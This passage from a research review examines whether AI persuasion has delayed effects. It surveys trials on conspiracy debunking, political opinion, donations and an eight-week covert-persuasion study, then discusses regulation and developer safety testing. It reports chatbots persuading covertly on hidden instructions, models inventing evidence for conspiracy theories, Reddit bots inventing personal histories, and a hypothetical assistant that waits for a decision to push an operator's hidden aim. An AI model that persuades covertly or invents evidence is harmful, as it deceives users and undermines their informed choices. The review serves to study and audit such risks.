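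The more detailed figures above predate a correction to the data and may have changed slightly. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the journal issued an expression of concern after Costello and colleagues found inconsistencies in their data. Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, explains that they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had added spliced rows to the public data set. In September 2026 they released corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The correction reduces the combined sample of the two main experiments from 2,190 people to 2,094. It does not change the main conclusions that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect was still there after two months.

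Costello and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because people had thought the arguments through. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied how the chatbot tried to persuade people. It became substantially less effective only when told not to use factual evidence and arguments, which supports the idea that the arguments mattered. Another possible reason is that conspiracy theories tend to rest on particular claims. Someone who learns that a photograph was misdated will have just as good a reason for doubt in two months, whereas people hear new arguments about immigration or taxes in the news every week.

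One experiment comes close to testing how people respond to a later cue. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories that emerged right after two crises, one of them the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The researchers also measured belief in conspiracy theories that became popular afterwards. They found an indirect effect, in which the conversation weakened belief in the Kirk theories, which was in turn associated with weaker belief in the later ones.

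A new event that prompts conspiracy theories is a realistic cue. However, this indirect effect is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of randomised groups, because another trait, such as a general willingness to reconsider, could explain both changes. The first change was also visible immediately, so it was not a dormant effect.

### Political opinions after one month

AI's effects on political opinions have faded much faster than its effects on conspiracy beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Only the first experiment included the one-month follow-up, and the figures here are for its conversations with GPT-4o. Those conversations moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36% of the effect remained for participants' first conversation and 42% for their second,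 or about 4 points.

In a later experiment, the same researchers had a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, which made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. They measured people again later only in the first experiment, so it is unknown whether this extra persuasion lasts as long as the rest.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied opinions that people hold more firmly in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). In late summer 2024, they had over 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. People whose chatbot supported the other side's candidate moved towards that candidate by roughly 2 to 4 points out of 100. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary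 published with the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai report that about a third of the effect was left a month later, which works out to about one point.

This trial is more informative about the sleeper effect than the others because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and that knowledge could act as a discounting cue. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions roughly halved its persuasive effect. If knowing the AI's purpose had similarly weakened persuasion here, the effect could have grown as that knowledge lost its influence, but it shrank by two thirds.

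The result does not rule out a sleeper effect. People knew the chatbot's purpose before the conversation, and in laboratory studies, cues given before the message produced no delayed rise in persuasion either. There was also no comparison group of people who did not know the purpose, so it is unclear whether knowing it weakened the initial persuasion.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were held that day. Chatbots raised the stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points among people who already supported the chatbot's candidate and did not change it among opponents. The share who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. If these effects faded as much as the shift in support did, less than one percentage point would have remained after a month.

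### Political opinions after ten months

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of its experiments, 4,055 people discussed British policy questions by text, often taking part several times on different questions. Their partner was an AI model, an ordinary member of the public, a champion debater or a professional canvasser, and the researchers did not tell them whether it was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. Conversations meant to persuade typically lasted 14 minutes.

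In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, five to ten months after the conversations, with a median of ten. About 69% of them (2,782 people) rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4).

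After ten months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', but this difference does not show that AI persuasion is more durable. Given the margins of error at follow-up, the AI's share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%, and the humans' from zero to 26%. The AI's effect may have been larger at follow-up simply because it was larger to begin with.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they used the same questions and statistical models as in their preregistered analysis, which left little room to search for a favourable result.

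It is less clear why the AI's effect faded so much. Its advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. If information is the lasting part of persuasion, as Coppock and colleagues propose, the effect of such conversations should fade slowly. Perhaps people forget most of the 37 claims they read in a quarter of an hour, but remember the few needed to preserve a point or two of the effect.

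The experiments created few of the conditions for a sleeper effect. Participants saw no disclaimer or label, and they were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Finding out later that a claim was false would presumably weaken the effect further.

### Fast loss and a small remainder

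The table compares the trials of beliefs and opinions. All effects are in points on a 100-point scale.

| Trial | Subject | Immediate effect | Delay | Effect left | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theory the person believed | 16.8 | 2 months | About 17 | About 100% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political issues | About 10 | 1 month | About 4 | 36–42% |
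| Lin and colleagues | Presidential candidates | 2 to 4 | 1 month | About 1 | About 33% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI partner | Policy questions | 12.9 | 10 months (median) | 1.9 | 14% |
| The same experiments, human partner | Policy questions | 7.3 | 10 months (median) | 0.4 | 5% |

None of these effects grew. The three results for AI persuasion on political subjects also raise a question about how the effects fade. The simplest assumption is a constant half-life, as in the earlier worked examples.

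A constant half-life cannot fit both the 40% of the effect that remained after one month and the 14% that remained after ten. The ten-month result implies a half-life of about 3.5 months, but then 82% of the effect should have remained after one month, twice what the researchers found. The one-month result implies a half-life of just over three weeks. In that case, the 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months.

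A better fit comes from splitting the effect into a part that fades quickly and a part that lasts. If 14% of the effect is permanent and the other 86% has a half-life of about two and a half weeks (0.58 months), the share left after *t* months is

0.14 + 0.86 × 2^(−*t*/0.58)

| Months after the conversation | Constant half-life of 3.3 weeks | Constant half-life of 3.5 months | Fast part and lasting part | Observed |
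|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 91% | 61% | – |
| 1 | 40% | 82% | 40% | 36–42% |
| 2 | 16% | 67% | 22% | – |
| 5 | 1% | 37% | 14% | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The conclusion that fading slows down does not depend on the exact ten-month figure. At the bottom of that figure's confidence interval, only 3% of the effect remained after ten months. Even then, if the half-life were constant, 71% would have remained after one month, which is far more than was measured.

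The two-part formula deserves less trust. It has two adjustable numbers and matches two observations, so the close fit is no evidence for it. The lasting part of the effect may not be permanent. Forgetting often slows down without ever stopping, and a curve of that shape would also pass through both points and would leave about 6% of the effect after five years.

The trials also differ in ways that could explain some of the gap. The one-month figures come from GPT-4o, while the ten-month figure combines six models, most of them newer. Champion debaters chose the ten policy positions in the later trial because they expected to argue them well, and the effects of good arguments may last longer. The conversations in that trial were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes compared with an average of nine in the earlier one. To measure how the effect changes over time, researchers would have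 to test the effects of the same conversations at one, two, five and ten months.

Almost none of the effect on conspiracy beliefs had faded after two months, which does not fit any of these curves and shows that the half-life varies by subject.

Averages can also hide people who moved in different directions. If 5% of participants moved 20 points towards the chatbot's position after a delay, the average would rise by only one point, and ordinary fading among the other 95% would easily hide that rise. Even in the conspiracy trial, where there was hardly any fading, the interval is wide enough that about one person in nine could have moved that much. Researchers could look for such a group by checking whether opinions at follow-up are more spread out among people who had the persuasive conversation than in the control group.

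A temporary rise between measurements is less of a problem. In the earlier example of differential decay, the net effect stayed near its peak from the second week to the sixth, so a follow-up after one month would have detected the rise.

### Donations and petitions

Measuring opinions alone can miss a triggered response. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured actions, but only in the same session as the conversation. In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, a conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points and donations to the organisation behind the petition by an average of 8 pence. In the second, with 9,950 people, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone.

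The second experiment compared eight strategies, including one in which the chatbot helped people form an if-then plan. This strategy raised signing by 21.2 points, second only to a combination of all the strategies, which raised it by 23.7. But the differences were modest, as even the weakest strategy raised signing by 16.2 points.

The result for plans is also less relevant to delayed effects than it looks, because people could sign as soon as the conversation ended. They did not have to remember the plan after a delay or act on it when a later cue appeared. The plan may have worked by making people feel committed or by making the next step clear. A trial that asked people to sign the following Tuesday would better test whether a chatbot can create a plan that lasts.

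The effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated in these experiments because attitudes and actions responded to different things. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, support for the petition rose more when people said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87), but learning had no clear relationship with signing (−0.15). Both correlations were almost the same in the second experiment. So even if a well-argued opinion fades slowly, that is little evidence of how long a willingness to act would last.

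Of the trials here, only the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured people's actions again months later. It compared Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. In the experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation with Claude, with a canvasser, or with an AI about a non-political subject, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

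| | AI | Canvassers | AI's lead over canvassers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra giving right after the conversation (pence out of £1) | 21.3 | 6.6 | 14.7 |
| Extra giving about 4.5 months later | Not detectable | Not detectable | 1.4 (−2.2 to 5.0) |

At the follow-up, participants received a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Based on the interval for the AI's lead, probably no more than about a third of the original 14.7 pence remained.

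This trial comes closer than any of the opinion trials to testing for a triggered response. Months after the conversation, people again received the cue they had responded to the first time, the offer of a bonus to share with Save the Children. If the conversation had made them inclined to give whenever they got that offer, their second donations should have shown it. The trial could have missed a small effect, and a different kind of conversation might have had a more lasting one. Still, the immediate effect on behaviour, which was large by the standards of persuasion research, had mostly or entirely gone.

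Participants rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques that the researchers asked about. The largest difference, 15 points out of 100, was for prompting concrete plans, but this may not mean that the AI gave people plans that could have guided them later. The researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, not to help people plan, and its high ratings on all seven techniques may reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. Any plan would also have concerned the first bonus, since participants could not have known that a second one was coming.

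A more general limitation of the follow-up surveys is that their questions act as reminders. Someone who answers the same items about the same policy may recall a conversation and arguments that they would not have thought of in a voting booth. The retained shares may therefore overstate how much the conversation still influences people when nothing reminds them of it. But if an effect depended on a reminder, these surveys would have supplied one, and the effects still shrank or stayed the same.

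### False beliefs and their correction

The debunking trials show that an AI can produce a lasting change in belief when most of what it says is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can also persuade people of conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version did both about as well.

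In a second conversation, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and it rebutted its own false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level. At least on the same day, the first conversation had not made people resistant to correction. However, the chatbot had argued for the theory without instructions to prepare people for a rebuttal, as an inoculating message would.

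This procedure happens to come close to the conditions that Gruder and colleagues set for a fair test of the sleeper effect. The original message was persuasive, and the later correction completely cancelled its effect, but the procedure did not include the delay that such a test needs. If the correction lost its influence faster than the false arguments did, belief could rise again weeks later.

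If the false arguments faded like other political persuasion, 40% of their effect would be left after a month, and they would still be raising belief by 13.6 × 0.40 = 5.4 points. Belief would then be higher than before the experiment only if the correction had kept less than 28% of its original 19.2-point reduction. If the false arguments did not fade at all, the correction would have to keep less than 71%.

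Such a rebound seems unlikely. The correction was a factual conversation with an AI about a conspiracy theory, and earlier conversations of that kind kept nearly all of their effect for two months. The correction also rebutted the false claims and told people that the source had been deceptive, which together left only 2% of a false claim's influence in the experiment by Ecker and colleagues. But in the earlier conversations, the AI had not misled people before correcting them. A follow-up to this experiment would be one of the more informative tests of delayed AI persuasion, though leaving any participant misinformed for weeks would be hard to justify ethically.

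Corrections may also work less well against a chatbot that misleads people without lying. When GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate arguments in the third experiment, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points. In about 15% of these conversations, it did not argue for the theory. In the rest, it mostly relied on true facts that gave a false impression when taken out of context, so a correction would have fewer false claims to rebut.

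Results varied widely among later models. Belief in the theory rose by 23 points after conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, 21 with Grok 4 and 16 with Gemini 3 Pro, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Belief fell by 14 points after conversations with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory despite its instructions.

Believing a theory more did not make people much more willing to spread it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the proportion of people who would post in support of them by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised it by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and had no clear effect with Gemini.

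A first conversation might also make a later one more persuasive by raising trust in AI. People trusted AI more after it had argued for a conspiracy theory, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or a third of a standard deviation. People who started with one standard deviation more trust in AI moved about 5 points further towards whichever side the chatbot took. If trust gained in one conversation had the same effect as trust people already had, the next conversation would move them up to about 2 points further.

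That would be a conditional effect triggered by the second conversation, and it could happen even if people remembered none of the arguments from the first. This is still a conjecture, because the researchers measured trust just before they told participants about the deception, and trusting people may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

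## AI in everyday use and what safety tests look for

In most trials of AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a subject the researchers have chosen. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes mostly ask about other things, so anyone who wanted to influence them through it would have to wait for the subject to come up or introduce it. Velez and colleagues tested how well that would work in a preregistered field experiment in the summer and autumn of 2026.

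### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

The researchers built a chatbot platform much like commercial ones, with web search, voice and a choice of two models. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants used the platform for four weeks before the experiment began, and could import their preferences from their usual assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In the control group, 1,106 people continued using the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. Another 632 did the same and then had one overtly persuasive conversation during the final survey. The remaining 1,422 used a chatbot with hidden instructions for stealth persuasion. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

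The subject was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view, but only when the conversation had already turned to a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. It could add one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. For example, if a supporter of basic income asked how automation might affect lorry drivers, the chatbot could give an ordinary answer and raise a doubt about basic income near the end.

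| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude towards the chatbot's side (d) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Median number of words about basic income, in conversations that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade (d) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

Part of the tenfold gap is due to timing. People answered the questions right after the overt conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have last read about basic income weeks before answering. If the overt effect faded as much as other AI political persuasion has, about 0.14 would remain after a month, still four times the stealth effect.

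The effect was small mainly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the home page for all three groups, and the share rose to 60% by the end. That 60% includes some people to whom the chatbot mentioned basic income without clearly taking its assigned side. It argued that side at least once with 44% of the group.

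Rarity is only part of the explanation. Even among people who encountered the argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was 0.068, about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. A sentence or two in an answer about something else is probably a weak form of persuasion.

The effect also did not grow when the chatbot had more chances to raise basic income. The researchers predicted how many chances it would have by replaying each person's earlier conversations. The third of participants with the most predicted chances later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not shift any more.

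This null result does not rule out an effect that adds up across conversations. The whole stealth group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034, or roughly 0.03 per conversation. If each one added the same amount, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 more than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference. The experiment shows that stealth persuasion had little effect when persuasive conversations were this infrequent, but it does not show what twenty such conversations would do.

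### What happened afterwards

Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the treatment ended, but they cancelled it because the first effect was so small. That makes sense for a study of ordinary persuasion, but a dormant effect would also look small at first, and the second survey might have detected it.

Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear upward trend. Their estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023, and none was statistically significant. The final estimate of 0.034 is slightly higher than any of these, but it is based on three questions instead of one and follows the weeks in which the researchers had increased exposure.

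A pilot on the same platform is more useful here. In late July, the researchers randomly gave 4,423 participants one of two chatbots and paid them to discuss social media. One chatbot had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other had instructions to give a balanced account. The researchers removed both sets of instructions after about a week and kept asking participants the same five questions for another two months.

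| Weeks after the first measurement | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes to social media (d) | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

This is the best available record of covert AI persuasion over time because it has six follow-ups, each with more than 2,300 people. More than half of the effect remained after three weeks, and about a sixth remained after nine. The small rise in the seventh week is well within the margin of error. At nine weeks the true effect could be as high as 0.11, still below the initial effect.

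The pilot was not preregistered, and it did not test the sleeper effect because it had no discounting cue. It covers the simplest version of the worry, in which an assistant quietly argues a position and the opinion surfaces later. In the pilot, the opinion appeared immediately and then faded.

### Few signs of influence in real campaigns

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) first reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat skilled human persuaders in experiments with debaters and canvassers. If that ability carried over to politics, its effects should be noticeable by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of such effects in the November 2026 US midterm elections and found hardly any.

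Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messages should have produced a late swing towards the side that sent them, which polls would have partly missed. Instead, polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

Polls would also miss dormant attitudes triggered by the sight of a ballot paper, so the same reasoning would apply to them. But a polling error is weak evidence in either case. Polls go wrong for many reasons, nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a four-point error would hide a one-point effect. The strong experimental results also come from conversations, not from advertisements made with AI.

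CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that used chatbots to hold text conversations with voters. One was the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who was personally rather opposed to AI. The bots can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try to change people's minds. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), people in the political texting business disagree about whether AI will transform the industry or texts will remain a limited and annoying tool.

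Campaigns have difficulty drawing voters into long conversations. In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texts a million people would get about 17,000 replies and perhaps 2,500 long conversations. In the trial with Trump and Harris chatbots, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 percentage points. An effect of that size would add about 50 votes from the long conversations, or about 340 if everyone who replied moved that much.

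In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) thinks getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once you have it. Experiments avoid this difficulty by paying people to take part.

Foreign influence operations have not done much better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024, covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering. However, models have improved a lot since that report.

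In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, is between a typical person's and a typical professional's. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible influence than to the experiments, and also notes that the fundraising experiment involved fractions of a pound and that people may decide differently about larger donations.

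The same article describes a case of successful AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of human users, sometimes by inventing personal histories, such as being a victim of rape. The study drew heavy criticism for its ethics, but it suggests that AI can persuade people who aren't paid to take part and don't know they are talking to a machine. However, these people had all asked for an argument, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention first.

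These results are compatible because AI is very persuasive once a conversation starts, but campaigns have trouble starting one. That difficulty is less reassuring when it comes to personal assistants, because people open those themselves, often several times a day.

### An assistant that waits for the occasion

An assistant with a memory can wait for the right occasion to persuade someone without leaving anything dormant in their mind, because its aim can stay in its instructions until then. Suppose a woman mentions in March that she will replace her car in the autumn, and the assistant's operator has a deal with a manufacturer. The assistant could say nothing about cars until she asks in October which one to buy, then recommend one of that manufacturer's cars. All the persuasion would take place in October, although from the outside it would look like delayed influence triggered by a cue.

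The evidence against dormant attitudes doesn't count against this possibility, which also fits an older argument in the essay *Risks from AI persuasion*. The essay accepts that brief contact with strangers rarely changes what people do in important ways. But it suggests that friends and partners probably have much more influence because of the time people spend with them, and that an AI could gain similar influence without superhuman skill.

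Boosters and reminders work only if the first contact has some lasting effect on the person. An assistant that argues its case when the person is deciding doesn't need the first contact to have had any effect on them, though it may need that contact to learn when the decision will come.

A rough calculation shows how much timing could matter. It assumes that a full conversation moves attitudes by 0.36 and a brief mention by 0.03, that every effect halves in three weeks, and that effects add up.

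| What the assistant does | Effect on the day of the decision (d) |
|---|---|
| One full conversation eight weeks earlier | 0.06 |
| One brief mention a week for eight weeks, the last on the day itself | 0.12 |
| One full conversation on the day itself | 0.36 |
| One full conversation eight weeks earlier and another on the day itself | 0.42 |

The conversation on the day accounts for most of the effect. The weekly mentions together come to a third of its effect, but only if their effects add up, which nobody has shown. They would also be more than six times as frequent as the persuasive conversations in the eight-week trial.

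The trial provides some direct evidence about timing. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income shortly before the final survey. The stealth effect was 0.12 when the opening came on the same day as the survey, 0.10 within 24 hours and 0.06 within a week. This pattern fits the idea that a passing remark matters for a day or two and then mostly wears off, but it is only suggestive because these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

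People also increasingly use AI assistants when making decisions. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about half of American adults use chatbots and that some chatbots recommended candidates. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who asked AI to research their ballot or help them choose.

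So far, people seem to rarely ask chatbots how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last full week of September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. The share presumably rose as the election approached. Requests for advice about purchases, health or money must be far more common, and an assistant that tried to influence those decisions would seldom have to raise the subject itself.

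It is less clear whether repeated contact makes people easier to persuade. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people became slightly more willing each day to follow the chatbot's advice about relationships (d = 0.08 per session). By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. When the chatbot remembered them, people told it more about themselves as the days went on, and they accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions in a separate task. But on the first day they were less willing to follow advice from the personalised chatbots, perhaps because the personalisation felt presumptuous. The trial had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the conversations.

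*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data on a longer series of conversations. Each of 770 Italian adults debated one subject with the same model once a week for four weeks. The subject was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. The paper does not report whether opinions changed, but the conversations and answers are public, so other researchers can analyse them.

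The data can show whether people grew less sure of their arguments from week to week or rated the AI as more human, but persuasion will be harder to measure. The study had no group without conversations, and the models were instructed to point out fallacies, not to argue for a set position. On one question, participants reported how much the conversation had changed their opinion but not in which direction, so someone who became more certain of their original view could give the same answer as someone who abandoned it. Of 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, and those who stayed may have liked arguing with an AI more than those who left. The last questions came straight after the fourth conversation, with no later follow-up.

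No one seems to have run the most important experiment here. It would give people an assistant with a memory for some months, have it argue openly or covertly when they brought up a real decision, and compare its effect with that of an unfamiliar chatbot making the same case. The eight-week trial came close, but participants had the overt conversation with a chatbot inside the survey rather than the assistant they had got to know.

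An operator who tried this would also risk losing users. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed quickly. Even the restrained instructions in the eight-week trial made people slightly less willing to recommend the platform or keep using it (0.11 standard deviations for both). An assistant that waits until someone asks for a recommendation would be harder to catch, because the person wanted one, but there would still be a written record of what it said.

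This way of producing what looks like delayed influence requires the fewest doubtful assumptions about human memory, and the argument for it depends more on access than on psychology. The evidence that it would work is the strong immediate effect of AI conversations, along with a few hints about timing and trust.

### What the law forbids

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company does not have to intend the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

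The article sets no time limit between the influence and the decision, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that build up over time, so a delayed or triggered effect could be illegal. But the article doesn't require companies to test for such effects before they release a product.

In February 2025, the European Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban. Their examples of subliminal techniques include briefly flashed images, for which the evidence of lasting influence is poor. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and leaves people free to decide. An assistant that argued openly at the moment of decision would probably be lawful. One with a secret commercial or political aim might not be, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm, which would be difficult if support for a policy had shifted by only one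 percentage point.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closer to a testing requirement. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its description of manipulation includes influence over several turns of conversation and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, which fits the eight-week trial well. However, companies can choose among many kinds of evaluation, and they do not have to measure people again later or present a cue. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models who break the underlying rules in the Act.

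### What developers test

Google DeepMind's safety framework sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. In September 2025, the company added one for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. The definition doesn't specify when the change has to appear.

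Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps the threshold for harmful manipulation, which it lists among its misuse risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but says it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Google DeepMind does test manipulation on people. In one study (Google DeepMind, 2026), researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. Afterwards, the researchers measured participants' attitudes again and gave them a chance to act. They also measured how often the models tried to manipulate people and how often they succeeded.

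Measuring behaviour as well as attitudes is a strength, since the petition experiments found that the two hardly correlate. But in the published outline, the second measurement is followed only by a final survey and a debriefing, with no later follow-up. The debriefing would also complicate any follow-up, because people who have just learned that a model was steering them are no longer like ordinary users. Researchers could postpone the debriefing for some participants, though this would raise ethical concerns.

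OpenAI has moved in the other direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. The April 2025 version removed it and left the subject to other measures, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Even before the removal, the published tests had not measured delayed effects. Linch describes an evaluation in which contractors rated arguments that models had written in the style of the same Reddit forum, and GPT-4o's ranked at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. Such ratings are weak evidence of whether a text changes anyone's mind, either immediately or six weeks later.

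None of these laws or frameworks requires a company to test people again after a delay or to check whether a later cue changes their response. The evidence so far suggests that this gap matters more for estimating how long ordinary persuasion lasts than for detecting dormant attitudes. A test that ends with the conversation would give the same score to a model whose effect disappears in a week and one whose effect on beliefs lasts for two months.

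The more serious omission is what assistants do over many sessions, which companies could test without persuading anyone. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that most evaluations count only measurable success and miss failed attempts that might still sow doubt or persuade a more vulnerable audience. It instead tests whether a model tries to persuade. Velez and colleagues similarly point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outside auditors could find it by comparing answers to the same questions over time. An auditor could create simulated users who mention a coming election or purchase, let the assistant's memory build up over several weeks of unrelated conversations, and then have them ask for advice. If the assistant's advice differed from what it gave a new user, and nothing the simulated user had said explained the difference,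 the auditor would have found an assistant that waits for an opportunity to persuade, without having to measure delayed effects in people.
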